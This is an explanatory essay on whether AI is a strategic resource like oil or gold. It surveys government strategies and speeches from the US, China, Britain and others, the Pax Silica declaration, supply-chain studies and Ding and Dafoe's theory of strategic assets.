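# Competition among states over AI as a strategic resource, and the claim that it is a new oil or gold

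## What is claimed about AI as a strategic resource

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks that normally require human thought, such as translating a letter, writing a program or reading an X-ray. Governments increasingly say it will determine which countries are rich and strong. To explain its importance, politicians, executives and commentators often compare AI, or something it needs, to oil, and occasionally to gold.

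Three claims run through this talk:

- AI is decisive for national power.
- AI resembles oil or gold, so the politics of those commodities tells governments what to expect.
- Competition over AI makes states less careful about its dangers.

People who say that AI is decisive can mean something moderate or something extreme. In the moderate version, AI is a general-purpose technology that, like electricity, changes many industries and brings benefits as it spreads through them. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, supports this view with the example of the industrial revolution. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany but grew by only 7 percent in Russia, which industrialised late. The early industrialisers turned their wealth into military power. This process took decades, and it benefited countries that used machines across the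 whole economy. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, stress equipment more than adoption, and expect AI infrastructure to shape the global balance of power.

The extreme version of the claim concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that would do most mental work at least as well as the most competent humans. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report the belief that the first country to build one could dominate the world. AI systems already help engineers write AI software. The argument is that better systems would help more and might also improve the hardware, so each generation would arrive sooner than the last. A country that began this process a few months early might then gain a permanent lead.

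In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) doubt the last step, because knowledge leaks to competitors. In September 2024 the American company OpenAI released o1, its first model built to work through a problem at length before answering, but kept quiet about the method. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model of the same kind. This one case does not prove that every lead will be short, and Arbel and Tokson grant that the makers of stealth aircraft and of the most advanced chip-printing machines have stayed ahead for decades. They think a lasting lead in AI would require self-improvement to grow exponentially, and they see reasons to expect diminishing returns instead.

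The three claims are independent of each other. Governments may race to develop AI even if it is unlike oil, for example because outsiders can copy it. AI could also resemble oil without being decisive, since oil gives Saudi Arabia leverage but not global leadership, as Air Street Press, an investor's blog, points out. Governments may cut corners because they believe AI is decisive, even if it is not. Arbel and Tokson argue that this belief can bring about the race it describes, since each country's investment looks like a threat to the other. Abiri (2025) separates the questions in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, leaving aside whether "arms race" is an apt description and asking only whether dropping safety rules would deliver the national security that its advocates promise.

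The word "strategic" needs some care too, because people often use it to mean no more than "important". Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, give it a narrower sense. A strategic asset is a good or technology that needs attention from the top of the state because markets and individual agencies will not secure the national interest in it on their own. They put this as a rough formula:

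strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is economic or military usefulness. An externality is a cost or benefit to others that the person or firm making a decision does not count. Nationalization here means the degree to which those uncounted effects help one nation against another, not state ownership. An asset's strategic level is the product of these three terms, so a low score on any of them lowers the whole. Machine guns matter to every army, but armies can readily buy them, so no president has to think about the supply. Basic medical research has a limited strategic level because it benefits everyone, including rivals. Nitrates scored high on all three terms during the First World War because Germany needed them for explosives and a British blockade lay between it and Chile, the main supplier.

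### What goes into AI and what comes out

People who compare AI to oil often mean different things by "AI". To build a modern system, developers gather data, such as text or images, and apply an algorithm, a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs fit the data better. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which requires compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI systems. Compute comes from AI chips, which are processors built for these calculations and housed in data centres. Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC relies on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes.

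CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, groups the inputs to AI into a triad of data, algorithms and compute. AI also requires electricity and skilled people. Data centres used 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023, a share that forecasters expect to triple by 2028, according to CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil*. Companies compete for people who can invent the algorithms and run the experiments.

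These inputs differ in how easily a country can keep them to itself. Chips are physical objects, and a chip in use by one customer is unavailable to others. Algorithms spread through published papers and when competitors hire researchers who know them. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. The amount of data a country produces is a poor guide to what it can do with that data. According to a separate CSET paper on military AI, developers must first store, clean and label data for a particular use, and commercial data, which China may have in abundance, transfers poorly to the battlefield.

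The output is a model, in effect a large file of numbers, and the work that the model does. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. Copying the file costs little, but running it for millions of users takes chips and electricity for every question, so compute is needed both to make the model and to use it. That helps explain why, according to press reporting cited in IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, OpenAI spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries. A government that wants more of the output can therefore try to build models, buy chips, or rent the use of somebody else's model, and only some of these options resemble buying oil.

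### From data to compute: the history of the oil slogan

The slogan "data is the new oil" began in marketing, where Clive Humby, a British mathematician, coined it in 2006. It was the title of a speech to a conference of the Association of National Advertisers, according to *Data as a commodity*, a page by the ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator. *Clive Humby*, the University of Sheffield's profile of its visiting professor, explains the analogy through refining, by-products and distilling: raw data, like crude oil, needs processing before a business can use it. Michael Palmer, of the same advertisers' association, compared analysing data to turning crude into petrol, plastic and chemicals.

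*Sorry, Data Is Not the New Oil* (2018), from the Washington think tank ITIF, observes that people instead understood Humby to mean that data had become the most valuable commodity in the economy. In May 2017 *The Economist* declared that the world's most valuable resource was no longer oil but data. As *An Audience of One*, a marketing book, recounts, the magazine was concerned about monopoly, because data was now drawing the attention of antitrust regulators as oil had a century earlier. The comparison had shifted from refining, which was Humby's concern, to control of the market.

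Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist turned venture capitalist, applied the slogan to countries as well as companies. *China Is to Data What Saudi Arabia Is to Oil* (Gao and Wu, 2018) reports that he told a forum in China on 16 September 2018 that if data were the petroleum of the AI era, China would be Saudi Arabia. His book *AI Superpowers* includes a version of the line, and The Wire China reports that American senators eagerly read advance copies. Lee based the comparison on an argument about timing. At a conference covered by Fortune (2018), he said that AI had moved from an age of discovery to an age of implementation, in which countries compete to apply the technology rather than invent it. China had many capable entrepreneurs and a population that used its phones constantly and produced data all day. If the main discoveries had already been made, a large stock of data would be a natural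 endowment, much like an oil field.

ITIF objected to the slogan in January 2018, months before Lee's speech, arguing that several companies can use the same data at once, whereas oil burned by one buyer is gone for the rest. Air Street Press blames the slogan for a scarcity mindset in which governments guarded data with localisation laws as though it were valuable in itself. Lee's premise about discovery has also held up poorly, since o1, released six years after his speech, came from a new method.

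Commentators now often compare compute, rather than data, to oil. When data was getting the attention, CSET complained that policymakers treated compute as a boring commodity. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, gives the fullest statement of the newer comparison. It holds that compute, like oil, is scarce, concentrated, controllable, and useful to both economies and armies. Controllability is the new element. IAPS compares the American oil embargo on Japan in 1941 to today's export controls, which are government limits on selling listed goods or technology to named countries or buyers. Its argument depends on whether one state can deny a supply to another, and does not involve Humby's point about refining.

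The comparison also appears in diplomacy. The prologue to the Pax Silica Declaration, an American initiative on AI supply chains, says that the twentieth century "ran on oil and steel" and the present one "runs on compute and the minerals that feed it". CSIS, a Washington think tank that quotes it, accepts much of the parallel but notes that compute cannot be captured at a single place. It depends on chips, software, energy and data centres, each of which could be a chokepoint, a stage of supply that a few parties control. Joshi (2025), a professor of AI and analytics, extends the comparison to the whole infrastructure, writing that chips, data centres and energy together may define this century's geopolitics as oil defined the last one's. A claim that "AI is the new oil" may therefore be about data, chips or entire power grids, and evidence about one does not apply to the others.

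### Three meanings of gold

The comparison to gold is used more loosely than the one to oil. Pistor (2020), in *Preventing Data Authoritarianism*, rejects the idea that data is a resource "just like oil and gold", treating the two comparisons as if they made the same point. People who use the gold comparison may mean any of three things.

In a gold rush, many people arrive at once and spend heavily before they know how much gold there is. Comparing AI to a gold rush is therefore a claim about investors and their capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. A rush can happen without rivalry between states, and investors can lose money even if the resource is valuable. Chatham House (2026) lists growing concern about an AI valuation bubble among four trends that could reconfigure the AI race.

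Gold is also a store of value, and keeps its worth for centuries even when it lies unused in a vault. IAPS quotes a researcher's somewhat similar remark that compute is the "primary means of production of the future" and that "owning more will always be good". On this argument, though, compute will be valuable because it can be turned into mental labour.

In the last sense, gold is a hoard that one country holds at another's expense. Gretzinger's *The Compute Bloc*, a self-described speculative newsletter essay, suggests that compute is becoming a "strategic reserve" and that the world is dividing according to who holds it. This assumes that when one country has more, others have less, which fits scarce chips better than data, since several owners can hold the same data at once. The idea of a reserve is also close to the motive for sovereign AI, a country's effort to have AI systems, chips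 or data centres that foreign governments and firms cannot withdraw. Chatham House attributes the growing interest in sovereign AI to geopolitical tension and worry about technological dependence. A country can want such a reserve as insurance without wanting to deprive others.

### Technology race, arms race and caution

A technology race is a contest in which rivals speed up development because each expects an advantage from being first or ahead. Arbel and Tokson object that "race" implies a finish line, and that AI has none. But being ahead can be valuable even if nobody ever wins, so this definition requires only that at least two rivals respond to each other. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, by which they mean AI far more capable than AGI. If they are right, the United States may be hurrying against a rival with a different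 goal, perhaps winning Lee's contest to apply AI widely. A rush by companies can also be mistaken for a rush by states. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, stresses that profit drives the leading companies and that there are enough conflicting statistics to support any account of who is winning.

An arms race is the narrower case in which rival states build up weapons in response to each other. Scharre uses a 1979 test by the political scientist Michael Wallace, which requires abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more states of roughly comparable strength, caused by their rivalry. Normal growth was 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation; in an arms race it exceeds 10 percent and may reach 25. Scharre found that AI spending was far too small to meet this test. One estimate put American military research and development on AI at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 percent of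 the defence budget. Wallace's test concerns growth rather than share, but the conclusion still holds, because doubling the $5 billion in a single year would have added less than one percentage point to the growth of the whole budget. In a later interview with Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share at roughly 1 percent and spoke of an "adoption competition".

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She reports that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a particular weapon, but allow that a technology race could contain an arms race in military applications. According to a summary by the German research group PEASEC, an article by Schmid and colleagues finds a middle ground in which security, prosperity and status are mixed together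 and states rarely take the chances they have to cooperate.

Caution, finally, means using time, money and rules to reduce the risks of AI, even though this slows development somewhat. Signs of less caution would be developers running fewer tests before release, a smaller share of staff and money going to safety, or governments repealing, weakening or postponing rules. Working faster does not count as less caution if the tests remain as thorough as before. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft with tilting rotors, whose developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect because of schedule pressure. In April 2000 that effect caused a crash that killed 19 people.

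The example is good evidence that haste can kill people but poor evidence about rivalry, because the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline. To show that competition between states lowers caution, one must show that caution fell and that it would not have fallen without the rival. Official explanations are weak evidence for the second point. Abiri argues that companies that prefer freedom to accountability, and politicians who prefer simple stories, benefit from the belief that winning requires dropping safety rules. Arbel and Tokson warn that laboratories that would have neglected safety anyway can use the race as a "convenient alibi".

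## What governments say: speeches, strategies and orders

Governments set out their views on AI in speeches, national strategies and legal orders, which differ greatly in how far they commit anyone to act. A minister can call AI the key to national power in a speech without promising anything, while a president's order might require a department to produce a list within 60 days. The audience also matters, because officials tell allies, voters and their own civil servants different things.

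### The United States: a race to be won

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. *Beyond the Space Race*, from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, counts more than 90 actions for federal agencies in the plan. The House Republican Policy Committee sums up its aims as faster innovation, American infrastructure, and leadership in AI diplomacy and security. In the introduction, Trump's advisers liken the contest to the space race and expect the country with the largest AI ecosystem to set global standards and gain economically and militarily. This is close to the moderate version of the claim that AI is decisive, because it depends on how widely the world uses American technology rather than on reaching AGI first. The Stimson Center asks what the country is supposed to be racing towards, and traces the idea of a race to a winner-takes-all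 view of capitalism in which one side's gain from innovation is the other's loss.

In the plan, the White House also called high-quality scientific datasets a "national strategic asset", as quoted in *Trump Executive Order Launches AI 'Genesis Mission'* (Hendrix, 2025). This fits Ding and Dafoe's definition fairly well, because an agency that holds a dataset gains little from cleaning and labelling it for others to use, and may never do so unless someone above it insists.

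On 24 November 2025 President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order, an instruction to federal agencies that needs no vote in Congress. In the official text, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), published in the Federal Register, he declares that America is "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI and calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. In a press release, *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025), the White House instead named the Apollo moon programme as its inspiration. The two comparisons suggest rather different projects, since the bomb was a secret weapon and the moon landing was a public show of ability.

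Trump's order resembles neither very closely. It is a plan for applying a general-purpose technology to research. The Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories, must join its supercomputers and the government's scientific datasets into a single platform. Researchers will use it to train models for science and to run AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. The agents are meant to test hypotheses and automate laboratory work. The energy secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials, 90 days to identify the available computing resources, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on at least one challenge. Nothing in the order is about building AGI, and Trump names no rival country.

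The funding also does not match the comparison. *Scientific American* noted that Trump set no budget for the mission and signed the order after massive cuts to federal research grants. Seven clauses in the order make the work depend on whatever funds Congress appropriates.

American officials have also argued for speed to foreign audiences. Vice President J.D. Vance told governments at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, treats the speech as the administration's turning point and says the country is now publicly committed to winning what it sees as an economic and technological race. Vance's words are evidence that he ranked opportunity above safety, but they don't establish that fear of a rival was the reason. An administration that disliked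 regulation for domestic reasons could have had him give the same speech.

### Pax Silica: what the allies signed

Jacob Helberg, the American Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, described the twentieth century as one of oil and steel and the twenty-first as one of compute. Evertiq's *US launches "Pax Silica" initiative to secure global AI supply chains* (2026) quotes him. The State Department calls the initiative its flagship effort on AI and supply-chain security. Helberg's line introduces the Pax Silica Declaration but is not part of what other governments agreed to. The declaration's full text, reprinted in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, does not mention oil or steel.

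The declaration the signatories agreed to is much vaguer. They recognise AI as a transformative force for long-term prosperity and encourage partnerships at every stage of supply, from minerals and energy to chips and frontier models. They will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to all of these technologies. They also intend to act together, "as appropriate", against dumping and state-backed overcapacity in other countries, and to cooperate on investment security. In the most specific passage, they seek to use only cables, communication systems and data centres that are free from the control of "countries or entities of concern". The declaration contains no sums of money, quantities, deadlines or penalties, and Australian Mining's *Australia signs key declaration bolstering importance of critical minerals* describes it as non-binding.

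China is not named either, but readers have easily inferred that it is meant. The Asia Society's *ASEAN hedges with Pax Silica* (2026) notes that American officials call the initiative a "positive-sum partnership", meaning that everyone gains, and promise to reduce "coercive dependencies", heavily implying that China is the coercer. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) says outright that the aim is a coalition to compete with China. According to NE Global, Chinese critics see the initiative as a bloc that shuts outsiders out of advanced technology.

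Seven countries signed the Pax Silica Declaration on 12 December 2025: Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. This list comes from the Australian government's copy, *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. NE Global's copy has a second paragraph recalling President Trump's call for a new era of economic diplomacy under American leadership. The Australian copy lacks this paragraph and goes straight on to supply chains. The difference may only reflect two drafts in circulation, though a tribute to Trump is clearly more useful to the American government than to the Australian one.

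Pax Silica's membership then grew quickly. India joined in February 2026, the Philippines in April and the EU on 25 June. In *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), the European Commission cited secure silicon supply chains and new opportunities for European business. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August, along with 35 countries that had signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that the statement commits countries to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. It is the clearest case of an international text that ties the contest over AI to lighter rules, though its signatories may already have preferred such rules.

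### Britain: a currency and a keystone

Liz Kendall, Britain's technology secretary, spoke on 28 April 2026 at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence and security think tank in London. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, Kendall (2026) said that every age has a "defining currency" and that countries get ahead by mastering it. She named navies, railways and power grids as past examples and AI as today's, calling it the engine of both economic and hard power.

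Kendall's examples of "currency" are unlike gold, and they mix two kinds of advantage. Railways and power grids bring benefits when the whole economy uses them, which is the argument Scharre makes about the industrial revolution, and a country can benefit from its grid however good its neighbour's is. A navy's value, however, depends on how it compares with other navies. The two kinds of advantage call for different policies, because Britain needs to adopt AI widely if it is like a grid, but needs more of it than its rivals have if it is like a navy.

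She also claimed that rivalry between states is driving the technology boom. She said China is spending billions on semiconductors to catch up, America is spending billions on drones and autonomous warfare to stay ahead, and countries that glimpse a new technology rush to build it first. She added that five companies now control 70 percent of the world's AI compute, up from about 60 percent a year earlier. She concluded that Britain needs more control. Some governments, she said, take sovereignty to mean building everything at home, from energy to applications. Britain would instead keep buying the best foreign technology, reduce its dependence in a few priority areas, and try to become a "keystone", a partner that others cannot do without. Her tone on caution differed from Vance's, as she presented safety and security as a way to future-proof technology rather than as something that stifles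 innovation or speed.

The American government restricted access to Anthropic's latest models outside the United States, and IPPR's *Public sector worryingly dependent on US tech* lists this among the developments that led Britain to prioritise digital sovereignty. In October 2026 the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the British government, warned in a letter to the AI minister that the country risked becoming a "high-value AI customer" with no say in the technology. Cyprus Mail's *UK urged to build domestic tech capabilities or lose AI sovereignty* (2026) reports that the council wanted Britain to keep access to the world's best systems and have some domestic capability, perhaps including a publicly governed British model.

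Britain is evidently not trying to beat the United States or China. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian international affairs institute oiip, argues that there are two separate contests. It considers AI a first-past-the-post race between Washington and Beijing, a claim open to the doubts that Arbel and Tokson raise about lasting leads. It argues that every other country can get AI that is good enough without building frontier models, and has to choose among forms of "managed dependency". This second argument fits Kendall's speech well.

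### China: competition and a public good

In official texts, China's government describes AI as a competition more readily than as a race with a winner. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. The plan described AI as a strategic technology and a new focus of international competition, and aimed to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also aimed to give China a first-mover advantage, and belief in such an advantage is the basis of a technology race.

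In October 2018, Xi Jinping presented AI as a means of gaining the initiative in global technological competition, speaking at a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership. At another Politburo session on AI in April 2025, he told members to recognise the gaps in China's position, pursue self-reliance in chips and basic software, and direct the work towards applications. He also warned of unprecedented risks and said that AI could be an international public good.

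Since then China has put more emphasis on applying AI. In August 2025 the State Council issued its AI Plus policy, instructing ministries and provinces to spread AI through research, industry, consumption, public services and government. It set targets of more than 70 percent uptake of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. In October the party issued its recommendations for the fifteenth five-year plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. It called for China to seize the commanding heights of AI's industrial application and to take extraordinary measures to achieve breakthroughs in chips. The military metaphor here refers to factories and services that use AI. This supports Rendall and colleagues' doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, although a government that wanted superintelligence might not announce it in a five-year plan.

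Chinese leaders talk mostly about cooperation when they address foreign audiences. The National Institute for Public Policy dates Beijing's response to the American turn to 26 July 2025, three days after the Action Plan, when Premier Li Qiang spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Li proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation and warned against letting AI become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. The message suits a country that the United States is trying to exclude through export controls, and it appeals to developing countries that fear exclusion themselves. China may be sincere too, since it can want an open market for its technology and also want to lead that market.

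### Russia, the EU, India and the Emirates

Vladimir Putin made the most quoted statement of the extreme view on 1 September 2017, when he told schoolchildren in a televised lesson that whoever becomes the leader in AI will rule the world. He added, in a part that is usually left out, that nobody should have a monopoly and that if Russia led, it would share its knowledge with others, as it did with nuclear technology. By November 2023 he was making a defensive argument for sovereign AI. At a Moscow conference on AI, he complained that Western models ignored Russian culture and called foreign dominance of AI in Russia unacceptable.

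Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told the Paris summit in February 2025 that the AI race was far from over and that global leadership was still open. Two months later the Commission published a plan to make Europe an "AI continent". A politician who wants support for a late start has to present the race as both important and unfinished. Kendall made the same case for AI chips, rejecting as defeatist the view that Britain was too late.

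Indian officials have given more weight to access. NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, called its 2018 strategy "AI for All" and proposed that India develop applications for the roughly 40 percent of humanity that lives in poorer countries. As co-chair of the Paris summit, Prime Minister Narendra Modi asked for open-source systems and for access for the global South. India nevertheless joined Pax Silica a year later. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that India also has sovereign AI goals, so American technology will have to compete with Indian alternatives. Joining therefore shows that India wants access to American technology, but it is weak evidence of whether India has taken a side.

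The United Arab Emirates adopted a strategy that aims to make it one of the leading nations in AI by 2031. Its first objective is to build a reputation as a destination for AI, which suits a small, rich country that wants to attract companies and talent and does not require defeating a rival. The US government describes its relationship with the Emirates in terms of alliance. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Helberg praised the Emirates' courage in a trying time and said the two countries were working closely on an AI Acceleration Partnership.

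### Reading the documents in bulk

Selective quotation can make governments' AI strategies seem either warlike or friendly. Researchers have tried to avoid this by reading many documents with the same list of questions.

Schmid, Lambach, Diehl and Reuter analysed 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the EU for their article *Arms Race or Innovation Race?*. A German summary, *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* (Schmid, Diehl and Reuter, 2025), describes the four features they examined: what each side stands to gain or lose, who takes part, what motivates them, and what they take AI to be. In a pure arms race, one side's gain would be the other's loss, unified states would compete for the sake of security, and they would see AI as a weapon.

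The papers depart from this pattern on every point. The United States, China and the EU all waver between zero-sum thinking and the hope of mutual gains, though the EU leans towards mutual gains and the United States towards relative advantage. All three present themselves as organisers of networks of companies, ministries and universities. American papers treat security and economic motives as intertwined, while Chinese ones combine global pre-eminence with economic benefits and the fusion of civilian and military work. The papers mention AI weapons, including "killer bees" in a Chinese document, but all three governments usually present AI as a key technology for the economy and society. Schmid and colleagues propose the term "geopolitical innovation race" for this mixture of competition and cooperation.

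The paper's sample limits how widely its finding applies. The strategies it quotes date from 2017 to 2021, before ChatGPT and the American export controls on advanced chips, and it cites the Chinese ones largely in English translation. It also notes that the American state and industry have grown closer since 2025. Reading the Action Plan and the Genesis order in the same way would probably turn up more about winning, though the Genesis order would still look like an innovation policy.

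Researchers at the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge examined whether governments know which parts of the AI supply chain they have. They divided the chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, such as helium, chip design and data-centre capacity, and checked which elements governments mention in 117 policy and regulatory documents. Their *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compares the results with each country's "positions", meaning the elements that its companies supply or that somebody produces on its territory. Swiss companies, for example, hold nine positions but only one is on Swiss soil, whereas Vietnamese companies hold one and Vietnam hosts four. The report profiles 47 countries and territories, as well as the EU and the OECD. The documents come from 43 of those countries and territories and from both organisations, according to Infobae's *Un estudio revela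 que un tercio de la cadena de suministro global* (2026).

Governments focus on a small part of the chain. About a third of their references to its elements concern just four: state investment, standards and governance bodies, rules on where data is hosted, and national or specialised datasets. A third of the elements get no mention at all. Two of the four most mentioned elements concern data, so governments still emphasise data in policy even though commentators now apply the oil comparison to compute instead.

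Japan, Britain and Germany all leave strengths out of their AI policies. Infobae reports that Japan holds positions in 69 elements, second only to the United States, but names three in its AI policies. One Japanese company, Ajinomoto, supplies more than 95 percent of an insulating film that advanced AI chips require. Britain holds 41 positions and also names three, leaving out its strengths in chip design and industrial gases. *La soberanía en materia de IA es una ilusión*, an El Financiero article by the framework's creators, adds that German AI policy omits the country's hold on the optics inside ASML's machines.

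These counts may overstate what governments overlook, because an AI strategy is only one place where a government might discuss lenses or industrial gases. A ministry with a chemicals policy may already know what its companies make. The counts also don't measure power. Ajinomoto's film counts as one position, and so would a minor role in a crowded market. Liu and Turobov caution that having a company's headquarters or factory in a country doesn't establish that the government controls it. IPPR concludes that Britain's strength in chip design offers little bargaining power, which would make its absence from British policy a smaller mistake than the count implies. The study does establish that AI policies focus disproportionately on subsidies, standards and data. If governments treated AI as their predecessors treated oil, they would presumably keep better track of who supplies what.

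The same Cambridge project also analysed 1,041 documents from nine international bodies, including the UN, NATO and the African Union, covering a decade (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026). Given the prevailing story of rivalry, the team expected the institutions to be splitting along geopolitical lines, but found that the documents emphasise shared priorities. This is less surprising given that many governments had to agree on the texts, and bodies that work by consensus tend to leave out whatever their members disagree about.

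### Who gains from the statement

A speech is better evidence of what the speaker wants the audience to believe than of what the speaker believes. Kendall used hers to promote a £500 million fund for British AI companies and announce an AI hardware plan, both of which are easier to justify if AI is the currency of the age. Helberg was recruiting partners. Schmid and colleagues suggest that politicians may talk of an arms race to protect their country's leading position or to draw attention to gaps in its abilities, and that researchers and companies appeal to nationalism to win funding and support. These motives don't make the statements false, and a minister who needs funding can also believe that AI is decisive.

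Even insincere talk can have effects, because rivals read it. Schmid and colleagues think that describing AI competition as a race helps to create one, and Arbel and Tokson have the same worry about investment. A Chinese planner who reads that America intends to win has a reason to hurry, even if the American who wrote it was mainly addressing Congress.

Instructions to a government's own officials are somewhat harder to fake, because someone has to carry them out and others can check whether they did. Trump's 270-day deadline and the State Council's 70 percent target are both such instructions, and both concern the use of AI in laboratories, factories and offices. A secret programme to reach AGI first would not appear in published orders, but it would need chips, buildings and electricity on a scale that is difficult to hide.

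## Comparing AI with oil and gold, property by property

To judge whether AI resembles oil, one must know what made oil matter to governments. Ding and Dafoe offer a general theory that calculates an asset's strategic level by multiplying its importance, its externality and its nationalization. They explain where the externalities come from and apply the theory to oil, chips and AI.

### Why the factors multiply

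Ding and Dafoe multiply the three factors because they regard each as necessary. If they added them, a very important good would count as strategic even when ordinary trade supplied plenty of it. The factors are matters of degree, but they score them as ones and zeros to show how the test works. Wheat gets a one for importance and a zero for externality, presumably because many countries grow it and a buyer can switch between them. Ozone gets a one for both but a zero for nationalization, since a thinner ozone layer harms rivals too. Integrated circuits, the chips inside all modern electronics, get three ones. Beer lacks importance because it does little for a nation's power, even though a brewing technique that improves with practice might keep new companies out of the market.

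The M240 machine gun shows how this differs from the older habit of calling anything useful in war strategic. Infantry platoons and armoured vehicles cannot do without the gun, but most countries can easily build or buy it, so its externality is close to zero. Ding and Dafoe point out that American export controls still follow the older view, because the controls are based on military uses and users.

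An asset can also lose its strategic status. Steel was once strategic, but its production methods became standard and spread, and Ding and Dafoe score it from the 1990s onwards as important but without a significant externality. Some governments worried about uranium ore early in the nuclear age, until prospectors found plenty of it in many countries. Similarly, even if chips are strategic in 2026, they may not be in 2040.

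### The cumulative, infrastructure and dependency logics

Ding and Dafoe describe three kinds of externality, which they call strategic logics. The cumulative logic applies where early or large producers build up advantages that newcomers struggle to overcome. Their main example is aircraft engines, which require huge research budgets and years of practice. Chinese defence firms still lag behind the leaders despite government support. Private investors tend to put less into such an industry than would be best for the nation, because the payoff is distant and risky. Much of the knowledge behind stealth fighters lies in how whole organisations work, so a rival cannot get it by buying licences, stealing blueprints or even kidnapping engineers.

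The infrastructure logic applies where an asset improves many other activities and whoever pays for it captures only part of the benefit. American railways between 1850 and 1890 let workers move to better jobs, factories grow larger and food travel further, and the railway companies could not charge for all of this. Radar is a military example. Germany had an early lead, but its navy did not share its work with the air force. When British bombers attacked two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected them, but no fighters took off. The British had less advanced radar but gained more from it because they connected it to a working air defence system.

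The dependency logic applies to essential goods that have few suppliers and few substitutes. A company that buys from the cheapest foreign supplier does not account for the harm to its country if the supply stops. Platinum is one example, because Russia and South Africa have produced 90 percent of it since 1990. Ding and Dafoe exclude advanced weapons such as nuclear bombs from this logic, because a state that has them does not need to keep buying them. This exclusion matters for AI chips, which also keep working after delivery.

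Oil is the standard example of a strategic asset because all three logics apply to it strongly. The cumulative logic applies because a few large producers dominate the world market. Oil also improves transport, industry and armies, but no single company or military branch has enough reason to bring about all of these improvements. Countries burn oil so quickly that they struggle to stockpile it, which leaves them vulnerable if their supply is cut off. Before the Second World War, Japan got 80 percent of its oil from the United States, and the American embargo of 1941 had devastating effects on its forces.

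These logics can conflict. Before the First World War, Winston Churchill had to decide whether the Royal Navy should switch from coal to oil. Oil-burning ships were faster and could travel further, so the switch would improve the whole navy. But Britain mined plenty of coal and would have to import its oil from distant countries. Churchill chose oil and accepted the dependency. A government that adopts foreign AI across its hospitals, ministries and army today makes a similar trade, and it too must consider whether it can secure its supply.

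### Why infrastructure matters most for AI

Ding and Dafoe find that all three logics apply to AI but consider the infrastructure logic the most central, because AI is a general-purpose technology. Such technologies usually need decades and many further inventions before they pay off, so early investors collect only a small part of the eventual benefit. Electric power, for example, spread through factories only with the help of the steam turbine, which arrived about ten years after the dynamo. Ding and Dafoe cite a study of six general-purpose technologies that found large, long-term government investment was necessary to speed up their commercial development.

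They think analysts have given too much attention to dependency, perhaps because scholars of economic statecraft mostly study sanctions. Their example is chipmaking machinery, about half of which is sold by American firms. Refusing to sell it to China gives the United States leverage, but it also costs those firms revenue they need to stay ahead, and European and Japanese competitors may pick up the lost sales. A policy that gains leverage under the dependency logic can thus weaken the country under the cumulative logic.

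The article predates ChatGPT, and its claim about reluctant investors now fits some parts of AI much better than others. It fits data centres badly. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that five American companies plan to spend almost $700 billion on capital in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure. The claim fits chip factories rather well. TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though ChatGPT had already set off a surge in demand. They remembered earlier busts and would have borne the loss if demand had vanished, while much of the gain from a larger supply would have gone to their customers. The claim probably fits adoption best, because a hospital that works out how to use AI safely cannot charge all the other hospitals that copy it.

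The cumulative logic also applies more strongly to some uses of AI than to others. Ding and Dafoe describe a cycle in which companies such as Facebook and Amazon use data to improve their models, which attracts more users, who provide more data. Whether a country can keep a military lead depends on the application. It will struggle to stay ahead in recognising objects in reconnaissance images, because the methods come from open civilian research. It has a better chance with complex weapons that contain AI, because they require the same kind of organisational knowledge as a stealth fighter.

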